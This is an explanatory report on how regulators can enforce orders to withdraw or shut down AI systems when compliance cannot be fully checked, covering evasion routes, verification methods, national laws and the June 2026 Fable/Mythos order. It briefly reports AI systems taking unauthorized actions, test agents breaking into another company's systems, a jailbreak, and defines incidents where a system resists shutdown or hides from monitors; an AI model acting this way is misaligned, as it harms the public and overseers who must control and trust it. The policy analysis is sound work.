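# Enforcing deadlines to withdraw or shut down AI systems when compliance cannot be fully checked

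## What a shutdown order asks for and what a regulator can see

When a public authority orders a developer to withdraw or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the developer must stop supplying, running or training it by a set date. Suppose that date has passed and the developer has told the regulator in writing that the model is off. The public service has ended, the website carries a notice, and customers' software gets an error message. But no one outside the company can tell whether several hundred engineers are still using the model to write code and prepare its successor, or whether they stopped on the day the order took effect. The regulator has to close the case, look further or impose a fine, and most of its evidence concerns the public service, which was the easiest part of the order to check.

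### Models, weights and compute

Such orders are likely to target general-purpose AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as able to perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer, whereas a specialised system does one job. Each system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Developers set the weights through training, a computation that feeds the model enormous datasets and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. One such computation is called a training run. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for paying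 customers or the developer's own staff. Training and inference both need compute, which refers to the specialised chips and data centres as well as the amount of calculation they perform.

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. A regulator can therefore target the chips, which are bulky, use a lot of electricity and are hard to move, or the weights, which fit on a few storage drives. Training also has no clear end. The same report says that gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the first large run) and from extra compute at the time of use. An order that forbids "training" has to specify whether a week of adjustments to a finished model counts.

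### Five things an order can demand

"Shutdown" can refer to at least five different demands. A regulator may want the developer to end public access, which is called withdrawal if the developer stops new supply and recall if it also disables the system for people who already have it. The regulator may want the developer to end all inference, including use by its own staff, or to halt a training run. It may also want the developer to delete the weights or seal them (store them where nobody can load them without the regulator's knowledge), or to power down the computers. Legislators have combined these demands in various ways. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" to include the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how authorities halt running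 systems.

A developer can obey one of these demands while defying another. Ending public access even frees chips for internal use.

| Demand | What an outsider can observe | What only an inspector can observe | What may stay unseen even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| End public access | Whether the website, app and programming interface still respond | Customer accounts, access logs, contracts with cloud partners | Private access for a favoured customer; a lightly altered copy under a new name |
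| End all inference, including internal use | Almost nothing beyond leaks and company statements | Server logs, lists of jobs on the chips, staff accounts, interviews | A copy running at an undeclared site, or at a declared one under the label of other work |
| Halt a training run | Company announcements; much later, perhaps, a new model | Job schedules, saved intermediate weights, power and network measurements | The run resumed elsewhere from a saved version, or split into smaller jobs |
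| Delete or seal the weights | Nothing | The erasure or sealing of each copy the developer produces | Any copy the developer does not produce |
| Power down computers | Some signs of activity at known buildings, for instance in satellite images | Power meters and the state of the machines | Chips at undeclared sites; work moved to rented computers before the date |

Customers can easily tell when a developer withdraws a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its Claude models after a US government order in June 2026. It is more complicated to shut down agents, which are programs through which a model acts on other systems by sending messages, changing files or placing orders. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath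 them and the power supply. Different firms often control these, so an order that binds only the developer can leave part of the activity under others' control. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program keeps running on a customer's server, and instructions the model has already issued may still go through. If the customer shuts down its own server, the model remains available to everyone else.

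Internal use is much harder to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it, and reports that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or how they operate. One proposed US federal act that the paper examines would let officials request code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate, because purely internal systems "generate no signals". A regulator that has issued an order is somewhat better placed because it knows the company and the model by name, but it still has no outward sign of whether the model is running.

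Internal use can also be valuable enough to give a developer that has lost its customers a reason to keep the model running. Developers can use their most capable models to design, train or improve later ones, a use that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out as potentially concerning. Outsiders depend heavily on disclosure to learn about internal use, as the questions listed in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) show. They include what staff use internal models for, how long the models operate without human steering, how much compute they get, and whether they are fine-tuned versions (trained further from an existing model) or distilled ones (trained to imitate another model). The last question matters for enforcement because, if a developer switches off the named model and gives its staff a distilled version, the regulator has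 to know the two are related before it can ask whether the order covers the substitute.

Companies paused AI training in the summer of 2026, though they did so voluntarily. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had already resumed, and the Axios report on the pause, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), relied on the company's own post. The post also said that Anthropic had discarded three days of a training run in February and, in April, had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. Perez points out that Anthropic disclosed neither at the time.

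OpenAI announced a two-week training pause in August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after that while smaller-scale training continued, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that some training of its Astra model met its new security rules while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. The public knew of these halts because the companies announced them, and OpenAI's pause in training applied only to some jobs. None of this suggests that either company misdescribed what it did.

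An inspector can check that a file contains the weights of the model in question and watch an engineer erase it, but this shows only that one copy is gone. Deletion also destroys evidence and is hard to undo if the order turns out to be a mistake. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights. Sealing the weights instead of deleting them keeps the evidence but leaves a working model in storage.

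Of the five demands, powering down computers comes closest to something an inspector can confirm by walking through a building. It is also the bluntest, since the same chips may serve other models and other customers. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt logs that investigators need. It also does not undo anything an agent has already done elsewhere, and an inspector who finds the computers off still cannot tell whether someone had already copied the weights to another site.

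The inspector's column in the table assumes some equipment that does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI computing: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider the methods that rely on people the most readily available, though it is unclear how well they work. They expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress. The paper covers computing on thousands of chips over several months, where the party that might cheat is a state. A domestic regulator faces a weaker opponent, but a small team using one finished model may need far fewer chips and would be harder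 to pick out from everything else a large developer runs.

### Partial visibility and the two errors

A regulator has partial visibility when it can observe some, but not all, of the acts that would breach an order. Baker and colleagues separate checks on declared computing, which the operator has reported, from the search for undeclared computing. That search involves accounting for all the work at known data centres and establishing that no hidden ones exist. A developer could therefore try to evade a shutdown order by misdescribing a job it has reported, running an unreported job at a declared site (a facility the regulator knows about), or using an undeclared site. Full access to the declared sites would in principle expose the first two but not the third, because the regulator would not know where else to search.

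Legal authority to order a shutdown does not solve the problem of verifying it. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the shutdown itself under the House bill, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. Officials could inspect afterwards, but with the limits just described.

A regulator that cannot fully check compliance can make two errors. It can accept a developer's false report that a model is off and close the file while the model still runs, or it can punish a developer that complied. The second error can happen because innocent facts can resemble signs of a violation. Power use at a site may stay high because the developer has given the freed chips to another model. The logs may have a gap because the machines went off abruptly. A replacement model may answer in the style of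 the banned one because the developer trained both on similar data. A developer with no undeclared site also has no document to prove that.

The two errors harm different people. If a regulator wrongly accepts a developer's claim that it has complied, the public remains exposed to whatever danger led to the order, and other developers may conclude that a confident letter is enough to satisfy the regulator. Punishing a developer that did comply harms that developer and also weakens later orders, because a developer that expects a fine whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

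With a given body of evidence, a regulator can miss fewer hidden violations only by penalizing more compliant developers, and vice versa. Demanding near-certainty before imposing a penalty lets more violations pass, while treating every unexplained reading as guilt penalizes more developers who complied. Better evidence can reduce both errors. A regulator can make or avoid either error whether or not the order was wise.

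### A running example

Consider a regulator that orders a developer to end all use of one model, by customers and staff alike. The case has these figures:

| Element | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Time to comply | 30 days |
| Data-centre sites the developer has declared | 20 |
| Value to the developer of carrying on secretly at 2 of those sites | $10 million a day |
| Penalty | $20 million for each day of violation |
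| Regulator's belief, before any evidence, that the developer will have complied | 80% |

All the figures except the penalty are invented for illustration. The penalty is the maximum for breaching an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The example uses the full amount, but a real penalty could be lower because officials would have to weigh factors such as good-faith efforts.

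The order covers only use of the model. The developer may store the weights and keep running its other models at all 20 sites, so the buildings stay lit and the chips stay busy whether or not it obeys. Any secret use takes place at two sites the regulator already knows about, hidden among permitted work. Its value of $10 million a day includes everything the developer gains from it, such as faster progress on the next model. The penalty is charged by the day, regardless of how many sites are involved. The 80% is the regulator's estimate before it reads the developer's letter or sends anyone to inspect the sites.

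## The legal powers to order a withdrawal or shutdown

The order in the running example bans all use of one model, by customers and by the developer's own staff. In early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had an AI law that clearly allowed a regulator to issue such an order. The European Commission can require a developer to take a model off the EU market, but no provision expressly lets it stop the developer from running the model in-house. The United States has no general statute on stopping AI systems, and the bill that comes closest sets no date for compliance.

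### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. National authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

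Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission can require a general-purpose model's provider to withdraw or recall the model, or to limit its availability. Perez, who surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, found no other binding stop provision that applies to a general-purpose model itself. He reads Article 93 as covering market availability only. On that reading, the Commission could end the public service in the running example, but the engineers could keep using the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also lists a power to require risk mitigation measures. The Commission might try to use that power against internal use, but it does not claim there that it can.

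A provider that ignores a demand to withdraw risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Neither Perez's account of Article 101 nor the Commission's list of its powers includes a penalty that grows with each day of noncompliance, like the one the running example borrows from the US bill. Because the ceiling applies to the whole fine, a provider already facing the maximum could not be fined more in the same case, however long it refused to comply.

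A separate regulation on procedure came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation's first article, published on EUR-Lex, limits it to evaluations of models and to proceedings that may end in a fine. The detailed rules therefore cover the punishment for disobeying a demand to withdraw, but not how the Commission makes the demand or how a provider shows that it has complied.

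The Commission could still learn a lot about a model through evaluations. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the March 2026 draft of the regulation allowed the Commission to demand access through programming interfaces, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Providers would have had at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The draft also allowed interim measures in urgent cases with a risk of serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's outline of the adopted version mentions access and written observations but not interim measures, so the adopted version may not include them.

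Another draft, from October 2026, would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would matter most for hidden violations, which may be discovered only when an employee leaves or a later investigation turns up old records.

#### Fifteen working days for high-risk systems

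Article 79 sets a firmer timetable, but it covers AI systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on. When a national authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority sets, up to fifteen working days. If the operator does not act, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, an authority can also require measures for a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

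Under the Act, a recall can include disabling a system or taking it out of service after the provider has supplied it to a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use it. The people the deployer puts in charge of oversight decide whether to use it.

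Authorities can enforce little under Article 79 for now, because legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act requires providers, deployers and authorities to notify one another about risks and incidents, but Perez found that none of these duties obliges anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. An authority could therefore order a recall within fifteen working days and receive no document confirming it after the deadline.

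#### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue and reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues the office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials and a provider discuss the provider's safety practices, and the Commission expected to intensify them after August. One practical reason is that officials who have spent a year discussing a company's systems will know better what to ask when they need evidence. The approach also means that a provider can expect a long exchange before any demand to withdraw.

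The formal steps reported by early December 2026 were requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned model security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. According to Mondaq, such requests are a preliminary tool, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

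*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These actions fall well short of an order to withdraw a model, and the Commission has not yet used its power to enforce one.

### The United States without a general statute

US authorities have stopped a leading AI model using a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the company withdrew two models from all users. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the episode showed that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

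Other federal measures do not provide a power to order a withdrawal or shutdown either. Executive Order 14,409, which the president issued in June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. The relevant section expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by the president and executives of six technology companies, recommends internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Perez found no provision in it for halting an AI system. The Accord is also voluntary, so a regulator could not base a shutdown order on it even if its signatories had agreed to stop under certain conditions.

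State laws mostly require companies to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to notify a state office of critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law gives that office the power to interrupt the model. California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to a stop order. If a customer alters a licensed system so it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the customer must stop using the system. State and local lawyers can sue to enforce this, but other licensees can keep using the system.

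### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the federal government direct power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. If a serious incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The table sets out the emergency procedure in a House draft dated 13 July.

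| Step | What would happen | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The Secretary consults the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary, finds that a "covered incident" has taken place, and orders a proportionate response | The date by which the company must finish |
| Preservation | The company keeps the model's weights and its telemetry (the operating data that the system generates) | How long the company must keep them, and under whose control |
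| Notice | The company tells operators and users about the order and its likely effect on them, as far as practicable | How much warning they get before the system stops |
| Confirmation | The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order | Who signs, whether under oath, and what evidence comes with the statement |
| Verification | The Secretary must check compliance through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review | When the check must happen and how certain its result must be |
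| Appeal | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order | Whether the order stays in force during the court case |
| Penalty | After notice and a hearing, the Secretary can impose up to $20 million for each day of violation | How to count days on which nobody could observe the system |

The company must preserve, notify and confirm "as soon as practicable". That wording suits an emergency in which nobody knows how long a safe shutdown will take, but it makes a late response hard to punish. A company that took nine days could argue that a faster response was impracticable. The regulator in the running example avoids this argument by setting a 30-day deadline. The bill neither requires the Secretary to set a fixed deadline nor expressly forbids it.

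An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, so the company would have to keep the system off while it waited for a decision or risk the daily penalty. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal, so a company could lose its appeal without receiving any reasons.

#### Confirmation and inspection

The bill's most unusual feature is that it would require the Secretary to inspect "upon a confirmation" from the company, whereas many regulators may choose whether to inspect after an order. If the company never sent a confirmation, the Secretary would have no specific duty to inspect, but could still investigate under other provisions, using subpoenas and testimony under oath. Failing to confirm would itself breach the bill, and a regulator could penalize that breach without having to prove that the model was still running, which would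 be much harder.

Under a clause near the end of the bill, a minor violation, or one that results from a technical defect, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. If inspectors found the banned model still answering requests on one server, the developer could blame a faulty script. The clause would spare an honest company a ruinous fine, but a dishonest company could give the same explanation to avoid one. The bill does not specify whose discovery starts the 30 days, so a developer might claim that the period began only when the inspectors arrived.

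The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue in federal district court when a violation appeared to have occurred or to be imminent. A judge could then order the company to comply, which a fine alone cannot do. For violations outside the emergency procedure, such as failing to maintain a working shutdown capability, the maximum penalty would be $2 million a day.

#### Which companies and incidents the bill covers

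The bill would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a model that a developer used only in-house. It might also not cover a model released in the current year, which would have earned nothing the year before, unless officials treated it as a new version of an older product. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards, and could use those updates to close these gaps.

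An emergency order would require a covered incident. Under the bill, these include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include loss of control, which covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of harm. Many ordinary malfunctions could fit that description, though the response would have to be proportionate.

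The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. In July 2026, before the bill, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so it is doubtful whether the bill would have applied. A supporter could answer that the breach was no longer part of the structured test once the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill's text does not settle this.

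#### Prospects and the alternative of a court order

The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), his party will control both chambers from January. That makes some federal AI law more likely, but this bill may still not pass. The roundup also describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill, that would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

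Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would require a court order, so officials would have to show their evidence before the company has to stop. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials act first and a court may review the decision later. Going to court first protects a developer better against a mistaken order but takes time, and Perez cautions that even with a fast court, it still takes time to detect a threat and work out how to interrupt it. The extra time in court matters less for an order with a 30-day deadline than for an attack in progress, because a regulator that can give a developer a month can probably wait a few days for a judge.

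### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none has a dedicated organisation for using it. The minister in charge of science and technology can only recommend that companies build in the shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to activate a function that its system lacks.

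Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the same minister to order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. Such an order requires an investigation and a finding that the company has broken the law. This process is slower than using an emergency power, but it gives the regulator a factual record that could help in a later dispute about compliance.

Vietnam divides responsibility between companies and the authorities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act. A transitional rule allows the state to request the suspension or termination of systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026, if it determines that they risk causing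 serious harm.

China's powers to stop AI services grew out of its control of information. A provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Rules for humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, also require providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat, and to store the relevant records. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. These powers can end a service to the public, but they are less suited to finding out whether the company still uses the underlying model.

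Much of this law depends on what the company knows and reports. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not rely on the regulated company's judgement: imminent harm to life or body in Korea, and a finding by the Vietnamese state under the transitional rule. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more typical. Signatories commit to withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each signatory decides for itself whether they are. If a company can decide whether the duty to stop has arisen, a regulator may never consider whether the company stopped.

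### How rare binding stop provisions are

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement related to stopping. He counted public powers to order a halt, private duties to carry one out, and requirements to build the capacity to halt into a system. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act address a system in operation. None of the seven fully specifies when a company may start again or what it must preserve when it stops.

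The figure of seven in forty somewhat exaggerates how rare these powers are. Perez counted thirteen similar US state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none of them requires a stop. Counting them as one item would make it seven in 28, or a quarter. The forty also include technical standards, international declarations and company policies, which nobody would expect to create a public power. He also left out general enforcement remedies and laws on particular activities such as driving, so a regulator may sometimes have a usable power that the survey omits, such as the export controls used for the June order against Anthropic.

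#### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also examined how often anyone had stopped a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models from competing companies independently classified each incident, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements under written rules. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

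In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while the harm was occurring. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order by a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

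Agencies and courts together account for 99 stops, or about 8% of all incidents. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classified 340 as ones where someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. He concludes that, for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal and institutional problem than a technical one.

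That conclusion applies poorly to the systems that a shutdown order would most likely target. For agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so this reversal is weak evidence about a large language model working inside a company. A new legal power will not help much without a reliable way to carry out the order.

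The classification is also uncertain in places. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez reviewed 24 cases, chosen from the harder ones on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. He also decided in advance to treat harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though screening such content reliably is not technically feasible. Classifying those cases as technical gaps instead would make the legal gap much smaller.

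The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, which may omit successful stops that prevented harm. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. The study records whether a stop occurred, but not whether a company later restarted the system or kept using it out of sight. It supports the case for clearer authority to intervene, but does not estimate how often companies obey shutdown orders.

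### Objections to broad shutdown powers

Critics object that lawmakers are creating a drastic power without deciding how officials should use it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Rozenshtein makes a similar criticism of the June order. After that order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

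These are better arguments for a careful statute than for having none, because the June order showed that officials can force a withdrawal without one. The Kill Switch Act addresses part of the criticism by naming the official who decides, listing the incidents that permit an order and requiring a report to Congress. But its definition of loss of control is so loose that two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a given malfunction qualifies.

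Another objection is that a kill switch could become a weapon. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) has this fear in its title. When many important services depend on one system, an attacker who could issue a convincing stop command could disable them all. Perez, who favours stronger stopping powers, concedes that someone could commandeer a system that obeys "whoever plausibly asks". He would require companies to authenticate each command and to keep the means of carrying it out separate from the AI agent it is meant to stop.

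The Kill Switch Act reduces this risk in one respect because, as Anadolu Agency explains, it would create no universal switch under government control. An attacker would have to deceive or break into each company instead of seizing a single federal system. However, this also means that officials must rely on the company to carry out the order.

Shutdowns can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital or bank may depend on the model, and stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave records in disorder. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act deals with this risk less well, because the Secretary would have to consider it when writing the general rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency clause mentions only the nature and immediacy of the incident.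 For the general rules, the bill suggests milder options, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

An order to slow a model or disable one capability disrupts users less than a complete shutdown, but compliance is harder to check. After a complete shutdown order, an inspector who finds the model still running has established a violation. Under a narrower order, the inspector has to establish which version is running, what it can do and how much computing power it receives. A narrower order should therefore require the records needed to show compliance.

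Perez proposes several limits that would make emergency powers easier to accept. Each order would state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. It would also set conditions for restarting the system and name who can certify that the company has met them. Affected parties would get prompt review. The Kill Switch Act provides for review but sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting a system. A company that had complied fully would have no defined way to resume operation, so it would have less reason to give inspectors more than the minimum.

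## Setting the date and the steps before it

The best-documented government order to take a leading AI model offline gave the developer only hours to comply. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both for all users that evening. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

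### The June 2026 order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released both on 9 June. The public got Fable, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while a small group of organisations doing defensive security work got Mythos, which had fewer. Two days later Amazon gave officials a report about its researchers jailbreaking the model, which means finding prompts that get past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

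| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with officials |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and, by the company side's account, give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of US organisations use Mythos again |
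| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

People on Anthropic's side, including one who spoke to Axios, say the company was given a 90-minute deadline in the phone call. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. If the company's side is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. A deadline given by phone leaves no written record of what the company had to do by then or what would happen if it refused.

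The letter had no grace period. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, as the company explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

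Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American users whom the order allowed to use the model. This is over-compliance, in which a company does more than an order requires because it cannot separate the forbidden part from the rest in time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that shutting the model down for everyone may also have served a political purpose. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

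Over-compliance also misleads anyone trying to judge how well an order worked. The June order looked like a complete withdrawal, but Anthropic could have readmitted users it had verified as Americans at any time without violating the order. A regulator that wants a model withdrawn for everyone has to order a full withdrawal, because it cannot penalize a company for reversing a step the company took voluntarily.

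#### What outsiders could and could not confirm

Anyone with an account could see that Fable had stopped responding on 12 June. Its return was just as public, and Bove (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Nobody outside Anthropic could see whether its foreign employees had stopped using the models. Many of them needed access for their work, according to Axios, and their American colleagues could lawfully keep using them. To comply with the order, the company had to sort its staff by nationality while the models were still available in the same offices. That is easier than sorting the public, because an employer already has records of its staff's nationality or work permits, but a shared account or an automated tool could still have given a foreign employee access. Nothing suggests that Anthropic broke this part of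 the order. The two press accounts based on copies of the letter describe a licensing procedure and penalties, but neither mentions inspections or a duty to confirm compliance.

It was unclear which models Lutnick's letter covered. Its phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could be read as including Mythos Preview, an experimental version for cybersecurity research, but some organisations kept access to the preview, according to Techzine. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that the government had not published the letter, so the public knew its scope mostly from second-hand accounts.

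#### The government's reasons and the objections

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of Lutnick's letter, says he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report also carried by The Straits Times, found no basis for the restrictions in the letter except a reference to laws on that kind of risk. The two reports may disagree only about whether naming a legal ground counts as giving a reason.

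Officials gave other reasons to the press. Nolan (2026) lists Amazon's warning and concerns about cybersecurity and unauthorised Chinese access. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Hoefer notes that the claim about Chinese access had a single source. Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

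Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's report included one case in which Fable had produced code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tested other models on that case and reports that all of them could do the same, including several less capable ones. The company argued that if finding a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

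Some security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their view deserves weight, but Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, and the government never published its own evidence. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the order, accepts in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House must be able to take such a model offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

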